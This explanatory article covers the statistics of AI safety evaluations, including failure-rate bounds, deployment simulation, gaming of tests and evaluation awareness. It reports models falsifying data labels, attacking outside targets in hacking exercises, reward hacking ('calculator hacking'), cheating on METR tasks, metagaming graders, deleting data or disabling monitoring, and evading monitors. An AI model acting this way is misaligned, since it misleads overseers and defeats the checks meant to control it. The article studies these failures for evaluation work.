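The system card includes fuller numbers from an outside tester, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to get harmful code into open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly.

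Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. A hundred runs were enough to detect falsification as frequent as Sol's. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification.

With counts like these, readers can work out the upper bounds themselves:

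| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Planted targets (OpenAI) | None; number of runs not stated in the text | Unknown |
| Outside targets, internet not mentioned (AISI) | 60 of 499 | 15% |
| Outside targets, internet ruled out (AISI) | 2 of 500 | 1.3% |
| False data labels (Apollo) | 17 of 10,000 | 0.25% |
| False data labels, after the prompt explained the harm (Apollo) | 0 of 20,000 | 0.015% |

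The bounds treat the runs as independent and apply only to these particular tasks.

The reporting is uneven elsewhere in the system card. OpenAI gives 95 per cent intervals for its fixed collections of jailbreak prompts. It also gives Wilson intervals and the number of questions for tests of whether Astra can underperform on purpose without a monitor noticing. For the test of whether models accept a blocked command, the text gives percentages but no run counts.

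The counts behind a percentage help show how uncertain it is. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI describes as 53 per cent fewer. If the flags are independent, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the data would fit a true reduction of anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

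### When 200 runs are worth 36

So far, every run has counted as separate evidence, but in real evaluations many runs are closely related. Testers may write one scenario in ten wordings, or ask several questions about the same text. A model that handles the first wording well will probably handle the other nine well too, so those nine add little evidence.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how much the scores within a group rise and fall together. On results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that it was 1.1 times as large as the simple standard error on one reading test, 1.9 times as large on a set of maths problems translated into many languages, and three times as large on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage.

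A standard formula from survey research, the design effect, converts related runs into an equivalent number of independent ones. If each group has $m$ runs and the correlation within a group is $\rho$ (0 if the runs are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), then

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose the 200 tasks at the made-up gate are really 20 scenarios in ten wordings each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is then 5.5, so the 200 runs give about as much information as 36 independent ones. If all of them are clean, the upper bound is roughly 8 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent.

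In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect with a small maths model, repeatedly drawing sets of 100 school problems from either 100 templates or ten. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. With ten templates, 95 per cent intervals that ignored the grouping by template contained the true score only about half the time.

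The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, where Qiu found a much weaker correlation between tasks from the same software project. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

The problem is harder to detect when every run succeeds. The clustered standard error estimates the correlation from differences between the scores, so with no differences it comes out as zero, just like the simple standard error. Testers then need to estimate the correlation from other data. Qiu found that the results of ten earlier systems were enough to plan a test of a typical new one on SWE-bench. For the planted targets, OpenAI could check whether GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks were concentrated on a few problems, although Astra's failures, if it has any, might be grouped differently.

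When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small evaluations with grouped questions, even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

Corrections may also fail for measures that combine many attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attacks, estimated for the Astra system card that at least one of 15 attempts to hijack the model would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qiu examined a similar measure, whether at least one of 16 attempts solves a maths problem. With ten templates, 95 per cent intervals widened by the design effect contained the true score only 76 per cent of the time.

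Repeating each prompt more often helps only up to a point. Miller divides the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers, and repeats reduce only the second. In Miller's example, where the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly from trivial to impossible, even unlimited repeats remove no more than two-thirds of the variance. A developer that runs 20 prompts 10,000 times each learns the failure rate on those prompts very precisely but learns little about the failure rate on other prompts.

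### "No significant difference" and "no worse"

Developers also want to know whether a new model is worse than the old one. In the hate category of image tests, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI notes that this regression "is not statistically significant", meaning that chance could explain the drop. Astra may still be worse, and a reader needs the interval around the difference to see how much worse it could plausibly be.

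Suppose the old version of the file agent fails in 4 of 200 runs and the new one in 8. The observed failure rate has doubled, from 2 to 4 per cent, but the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, so the 2-point difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.3 points better to 5.3 points worse. If the developer treats "no significant difference" as a pass, it has an incentive to test less, since a smaller test has a wider interval and is less likely to find a significant difference.

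A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest worsening it would accept. It then assumes that the new version is worse by at least that much, and gives up the assumption only if the upper confidence bound on the difference is below the margin:

$$(\hat p_{\text{new}} - \hat p_{\text{old}}) + 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE} < \Delta.$$

With a margin of 1 point, the file agent fails, because the left side is 4.8 points. Now a small test counts against the developer, which has a reason to collect more data. If both versions really fail in 2 per cent of tasks, and the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of passing, each version needs about

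$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}400 \text{ runs}.$$

The developer needs fewer runs if both versions get the same prompts. A hard prompt tends to be hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out when testers compare the versions prompt by prompt. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance by a third. Miller calculates that testers then need about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80 per cent of the time. A non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin would need about 760 under the same assumptions, because it checks for a difference in only one direction.

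The choice of margin is a judgement about acceptable harm, but repeated releases can add up to a decline several times larger than the margin. If five updates in a row are each 1 point worse than the last, the fifth is 5 points worse than the original model, even if each update passes. The developer can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version.

### Twenty checks and ten checkpoints

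A release decision involves many evaluations, and any of them can give a wrong result by chance. If a developer runs 20 independent checks on a model that meets every condition, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of no false alarms is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so the chance of at least one is about 64 per cent. Google's engineers have the same problem when a project has a thousand slightly flaky tests.

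The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent false-alarm rate by the number of checks. Each check then raises a false alarm only 0.25 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one false alarm returns to about 5 per cent. But each check also becomes more likely to miss a real fault, which is a bad trade-off for a safety gate. It may be better to keep the checks sensitive and repeat any that raises an alarm, with new prompts and many more runs, under a rule set in advance.

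Testing more candidate models can make it more likely that an unsafe one passes. Training produces many checkpoints, and the developer needs only one that passes. If ten checkpoints are all unsafe and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. If all the checkpoints face the same prompts, their results are partly correlated, and the chance is between 5 and 40 per cent. Adding checks cannot make a false pass more likely if a model must pass all of them, because a faulty model still has to pass the check for its fault.

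The best of the ten scores also probably understates its checkpoint's failure rate. If every checkpoint fails in 3 per cent of tasks, each should have about 6 failures in 200 runs, but the best of the ten will have 3 or fewer about 80 per cent of the time. A developer that picks this checkpoint and publishes its score will usually report half the real failure rate or less, without intending to mislead.

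The developer can correct for this by retesting the chosen checkpoint on prompts that weren't used to choose it, and releasing it only if it passes again. In the example with ten unsafe checkpoints, this reduces the chance of a false pass from 40 per cent to about 2 per cent. But the developer has to accept the second result, because the risk builds up again if it tries the next checkpoint after every failure. If it trains on the failures and reuses the same prompts, the score may improve for reasons other than luck.

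## Predicting how often a model will misbehave in use

An upper bound on a failure rate applies only to tasks like the ones the testers chose. After release, users choose the tasks and send far more of them than any tester could.

The failure rate on a test set and the rate in production traffic can differ greatly. OpenAI keeps a set of challenging prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model from March 2026, wrote disallowed depictions of violence in response to 16.9 per cent of the prompts in that category. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that it did so in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary ChatGPT use, about 1,200 times less often. For extremist content, the challenging prompts produced no failures, but ordinary use produced 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

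### One failure in a million

For some harms, a developer also needs to know the chance of at least one failure across all use. If each request independently fails with probability $p$, and users send $N$ requests, this chance is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If a model fails on average once in a million requests, testers have a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure in 1,000 test runs. The chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent over a million requests and 99.995 per cent over ten million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, say that deployed models process billions of requests a day. At this rate of failure, a billion requests would produce about 1,000 failures.

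The rate of failure matters most for faults such as clumsy or rude answers, but a single success in getting weapons instructions may be enough to cause severe harm. A developer that wants less than a 1 per cent chance of any failure in a billion requests needs $p$, the probability of failure per request, to be below one in 100 billion. By the rule of three, showing that directly would take about 300 billion runs without a failure. Nobody can run such a test, so the developer has to extrapolate from a smaller one.

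### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A test usually records whether each prompt led to a bad answer. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead measure the chance that a randomly drawn answer to a prompt shows the bad behaviour, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 will usually look safe in a single run, but its elicitation probability is 0.1 per cent.

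With a different probability $p_i$ for each prompt, the chance of at least one failure becomes

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Much of this risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities. A small test probably misses the worst of them, so the method predicts how bad they will be. It converts each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and keeps the ten highest. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of this share is roughly a straight line:

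$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b.$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten points. The worst of $n$ prompts should lie near the top $1/n$ of the distribution, so they set $\ln(1/n)=a\psi+b$, solve for $\psi$ and convert it back into a probability.

This made-up example fits the line to two points instead of ten. Suppose the top 1 per cent of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-4}$, and the top 0.1 per cent at least $10^{-3}$. With ten times as many prompts, the size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On the fitted line, it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten, to 2.25 and then about 1.69. The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore produce the bad answer about 2 per cent of the time.

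To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts as the test set and a separate 10,000 to 90,000 to stand in for deployment, then forecast the highest elicitation probability in the deployment set. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

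Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. Forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

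Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence containing the instructions, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other wording. In a smaller test, the researchers drew 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telling keyword. The method still correctly predicted, in 75 per cent of cases, whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

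They also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, led it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer under any system prompt were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no system prompt in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, which is when a forecast is most useful.

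The method assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same source. This may not hold, because a real attacker changes tactics after each refusal and users bring new tasks when a model becomes more capable. The line is also fitted to ten points, so a different test set can give a different forecast. Jones and colleagues checked the method's forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because measuring the true rate at a larger scale costs too much. A forecast from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests would span six orders of magnitude.

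### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation avoids made-up prompts by starting from production traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents it as an addition to adversarial testing. The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It removes information that could identify the users, keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
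2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automatic audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the instructions for the grader, a language model that labels each reply. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, researchers run the same frozen grader on its real conversations and compare the rates.

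Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April 2026, several weeks after the release. The new forecasts were blind, because nobody on the team had yet looked at the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the release decision.

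### Right about the direction, less reliable about the rate

Williams and colleagues first tested forecasts of whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared the simulation with the challenging prompts on the nine categories of disallowed content for which both methods gave a forecast. The real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model ever failed the test, so it could not show a change. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

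The forecast rates also tracked the real ones, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 combinations of category and release. But some categories are hundreds of times more common than others, so any forecast that identifies the common ones will correlate well. For the 20 categories of GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

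The simulation did no better than the old rates in the main registered test either. The test scores each forecast by how surprising it makes the observed number of failures. The simulation beat the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$). An earlier version of the analysis had looked better for the simulation, partly because it mistakenly used 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 as GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts. Compared with the challenging prompts, the simulation scored better in 6 of 9 categories ($p = 0.047$), but the researchers had corrected that comparison after seeing the outcomes and say it should not count as confirmation.

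Some of the individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very good and others very poor:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
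| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation came closer than the old rate to the real new rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A developer does not know in advance which categories will change, so it cannot rely on the simulation only for those. However, a developer that uses the old rate as its forecast can never predict an increase. Lying about tools tripled between the two models, and of these methods, OpenAI could have used only the simulation to foresee it, since the challenging prompts do not cover that category.

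### Calculator hacking

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model would use its web browser tool to do arithmetic, then present this as a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, earning a high score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

Calculator hacking provides the strongest evidence for the method, but also exposed its worst failure. The researchers found this behaviour, which was not among the tracked categories, when they applied the audit to a simulated release of GPT-5.1. It was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases, so the success rests on one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The simulation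 also predicted a decrease from GPT-5.2, when the rate had actually tripled.

To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers separated two sources of error. First, they had GPT-5.4 write replies to its own conversations and compared the rate of misbehavior in these simulated replies with its rate in real use. The users' messages come from the same source, so any gap beyond chance must come from the simulated environment. Then they compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to GPT-5.2's conversations with its simulated replies to its own. The environment is the same in both, so the gap comes from the change in conversations.

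The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was generating the simulated replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT users, which they say they have since fixed. The 21-fold error therefore looks like an engineering fault that better software can remove. But the 2.5 figure comes from two similar models with similar users, and a new product or a much more capable model could change the conversations far more.

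### What the replay leaves out

The ChatGPT study covered only part of OpenAI's traffic. It excluded people who don't let the company use their data to improve models, Temporary Chats, business accounts, OpenAI employees and conversations with attached files. It also excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and all use of the models through other companies' software. People may behave differently in these settings, particularly in chats they have chosen to keep out of training.

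Each simulation also covers only one reply. If the candidate flatters users more than its predecessor did, a user might reveal more, ask for something riskier and get a worse answer later in the conversation. The replay cannot show this, because the old model wrote the earlier replies and the simulation ends after the candidate's first. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments.

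Even a perfect forecast would soon go out of date, because rates of misbehavior change while a model is in use. The researchers found that the rate in a typical category varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than between one model and the next. A change of model mattered more only in the categories with the largest swings. OpenAI also updated its system prompts during these periods, so users were not the only cause of the variation. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, although using a longer period gives more protection against seasonal changes.

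Agents are harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the files and websites it used have often changed by the time of the replay. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also delete data or leak secrets, so OpenAI has another language model write the results that the tools would have returned. This second model can use the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and a read-only connection to network services.

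OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time with none of the four aids and 49.5 per cent with all of them, about the rate expected from guessing. The figure depends on the judge and on the models being compared. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it was 42 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the judge and the simulated model.

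Researchers outside OpenAI can replay public conversations instead. WildChat is a collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. They correctly identified which of two models misbehaved less 63.9 per cent of the time. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger errors, by a factor of about 37, in the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain no more than two user messages, so they reveal little about how models behave in long tasks.

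### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI included experimental estimates in the system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and expanded them for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. For that release it simulated only the largest model, Sol. It compared the result with a simulation of GPT-5.5 rather than with GPT-5.5's real rates, so that distortions shared by both simulations would largely cancel out.

The simulation predicted about as much disallowed content overall as before. Only two categories changed significantly. Sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. OpenAI judged that the rise did not materially change the model's risk. It used a 10 per cent significance level and did not correct for the number of categories, so either change could be due to chance.

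The card also shows how easily the method's last step, checking forecasts against real rates, can fail. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since the GPT-5.5 card that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the model's real rates. An unchecked forecast gives outsiders little more information than an ordinary test score. OpenAI said it would make such checks a priority for future cards.

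A simulation of employees' coding work gave a clearer warning, predicting that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size in employees' real use. This match is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance would be, because some of the sessions replayed in the simulation came from an earlier version of Sol. OpenAI still released the model, arguing that the absolute rates were low, and advised users to supervise long coding tasks.

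OpenAI used the same method for GPT-6 Astra, replaying employees' coding tasks, and counted about half as many serious flags as for Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers do different work. The monitor also relied on the model's written reasoning. In tests that pushed the models to evade monitoring, Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating, so part of the drop could come from misbehaviour that had become harder to detect.

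### Rare and severe failures

Forecasts from production traffic are most useful in release decisions about frequent, moderate failures. If a model lies about tools at a rate of 198 per 100,000 replies in the simulation, the developer can estimate how many users this will affect and decide whether to delay the release. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

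New kinds of failure must be even more common for the audit to be likely to find them. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. They assumed that they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, and allowing for chance, the result rules out new kinds that occur in more than about one in 35,000 replies. A failure just below that limit could still happen more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

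A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. In a billion conversations, it would happen about 100 times. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include a larger share of risky conversations and then adjust the estimated rates to account for this. Jones and colleagues' method could extend the estimate to rarer failures, provided the risky conversations resemble future ones.

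Neither remedy works if the old conversations contain nothing like the situation that triggers the failure. A person trying to build a weapon will search for prompts that work instead of sending typical ones, so a low rate of misbehavior in ordinary traffic is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold. New abilities cause the same problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were working on some of the hardest hacking exercises in ExploitGym, and a random sample of ChatGPT conversations would have been very unlikely to include anything similar.

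## How evaluation results can be gamed

Gaming here means anything that improves a score without improving the model. Upper bounds and forecasts deal with imprecise scores. More runs make a score more precise, but they don't correct for gaming.

Suppose the file agent from the made-up gate deletes files without permission in 3 per cent of real tasks but in only 0.5 per cent of test tasks. It passes the gate 92 per cent of the time with 200 runs and 99 per cent of the time with 1,000. The bigger test makes the false pass more likely because it measures the rate in test tasks more accurately, and that rate is below the real one.

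Evaluation results can be gamed through the developer's choices, the training process or the model's own behaviour. The developer may tune the model on the test, choose a favourable setup or pick the checkpoint with the best score. Training may reward whatever raises the score, including shortcuts. The model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. The first two can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, an engineer who fixes a model's worst failures on a safety test and then reruns the test is doing her job, but she is also fitting the model to that test.

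### A hidden test set wears out

Developers often keep test prompts secret from the people who train the model. Those people can still fit the model to the test if they see enough scores, because each score reveals a little about the prompts.

A team that knows nothing about a subject can score about 60 per cent on a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions if it is told the score of each submission. It first submits 100 sheets of random answers, most of which score between 47 and 53 per cent. It then reverses all the answers on each sheet that scored below 50, which makes the sheets better than chance by about 1.3 points on average. Answering each question the way the majority of the sheets do combines these small advantages into the higher score, but the team would still score only about 50 per cent on 1,000 new questions.

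No developer would do this on purpose, but a team does a milder version of it when it tries 100 training mixtures and system prompts on the same hidden set, each time building on whatever scored well. This goes beyond the luck of picking the best of ten checkpoints, because each choice depends on earlier scores.

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed putting a program between the team and the hidden data. The team can look freely at its training data. When it asks how accurate a model is, the program measures accuracy on both sets. If the two results roughly agree, the program returns the training-data result, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a threshold, the team has overfitted, meaning that it has fitted its model to quirks of the training data, and the program returns the hidden-set result with random noise added.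 Because only these disagreements reveal much about the hidden set, the team can ask a very large number of questions if it rarely overfits, but it needs new data after a fixed number of disagreements.

The researchers tried this on data with random labels, where no method can do better than 50 per cent. Ordinary reuse of the hidden set made a worthless classifier look more than 60 per cent accurate. With the program in between, the reported accuracy stayed near 50 per cent.

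Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler rule for machine learning competitions in *The Ladder*. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose the leaderboard in the example starts at 50 per cent and the step is 5 points. A random sheet has less than a one in a thousand chance of beating 55 per cent, so more than nine times out of ten the team gets the same reply to all 100 sheets and has nothing to combine. But the leaderboard also wouldn't show a real improvement of 3 points.

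A developer could apply the same idea by counting attempts and having its testers tell the training team only whether each candidate passed. Neither method helps if the test questions have reached the model by another route.

### Questions the model has seen before

The most common way to game an evaluation is through the training data. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, which can include test questions, solutions and discussions of both. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident.

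GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because the flaws were known, Astra might have memorised published explanations of them. OpenAI was concerned about such contamination, so it built a replacement test from 20 severe flaws that became public between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

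On the new set, Astra got its own code to run on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which are the best evidence that it was not just remembering published ones. Twenty flaws are too few to measure a success rate precisely, because each one counts for 5 percentage points, but they are enough to show that the ability is real. The set will also become less reliable over time, as later models may train on accounts of the same flaws.

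Contamination in a test of dangerous capability makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so the likely error is blocking a release that should have gone ahead. In a behaviour test, contamination can make a model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned what a good answer to that test looks like. It may not need to see the questions to learn this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on made-up documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, without writing that they were being tested.

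### Three time horizons for one model

Even with fresh questions, testers have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) faced this decision when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon before release. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

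METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task Sol hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Depending on how METR treated such runs, the same data gave three very different results:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
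|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting every cheat as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

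METR published all three figures and considered none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A developer that published only one of the figures could have changed Sol's apparent capability by a factor of more than twenty, depending on which it chose, using the same runs.

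### Training towards the score

METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. But a model's habits come mainly from training. If an automatic grader accepts a shortcut during reinforcement learning, the model learns to take it. For example, GPT-5.1 learned calculator hacking this way and still did it after its public release.

Training can also teach a model to reason about the grader, which OpenAI calls metagaming. In one example OpenAI gives, a model being tested had an opportunity to falsify a survey. In its reasoning, it tried to work out which answer would earn the most reward and wrote that it wanted to pass, using "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. In another example, the model referred to both an evaluation and a training environment, so it is unclear whether it was reacting to a test or trying to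 game its training.

The open OLMo 3 models give a rare view of how this develops, because their developer published checkpoints from every stage of training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the models wrote that they were being tested. The rate was about 1 per cent during the main training. Although the developer wasn't trying to teach the models to spot tests, the rate rose substantially with training on example answers, collapsed with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. About three more weeks of this reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate between two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model that otherwise had the same training data.

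### Detecting a test and saying so

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The term covers three things that researchers measure separately: whether a model can detect a test, whether it writes that it has noticed one, and whether it then acts differently.

Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real use. They gave fresh copies of the model complete transcripts of its work and asked which setting each came from. Separately, one monitor checked the original reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation, and another checked it for metagaming.

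| Share of GPT-5.2 transcripts | Classified as a test | Model wrote that it was being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

In each of the six groups of traditional tests, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of transcripts as tests. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it misclassified were from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

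Smaller open models are much worse at recognizing when they are being tested. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 of them on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Some models seem to have learned only what a benchmark looks like. When the researchers formatted real requests like benchmarks and test prompts like casual messages, one Gemma model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

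The high detection rates for GPT-5.2 may overstate how often it notices tests while answering them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model whether something is a test doesn't show whether it noticed while it was answering. The model may recognise the test only because it was asked.

Statements in the model's reasoning are made during the test, but they miss many signs of awareness. Almost all of the 26.8 per cent for scheming tests comes from one large test of whether the model would sabotage a safety evaluation. On several of the other tests, GPT-5.2 never wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic has tried to detect unstated awareness with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that the tool found signs of awareness in more than 5 per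 cent of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. On seven of those ten, the model had never mentioned a test. The tool also gave false alarms in about 4 per cent of real-use cases, so the lowest of these rates may be noise.

Measures of how often a model mentions being tested can also disagree. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did this more often than the company's other recent models, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

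### Does the model act on it?

If a model detects that it is being tested, this distorts the result only if it changes the model's behaviour. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

In Williams and colleagues' study, a language model rated how much metagaming had influenced GPT-5.2's decisions on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 50.5 on the scheming tests and 72.7 on the reward-hacking tests, but only 0.08 in real conversations. Because the ratings are based on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, they are a reason to investigate but don't prove that GPT-5.2 would have acted differently.

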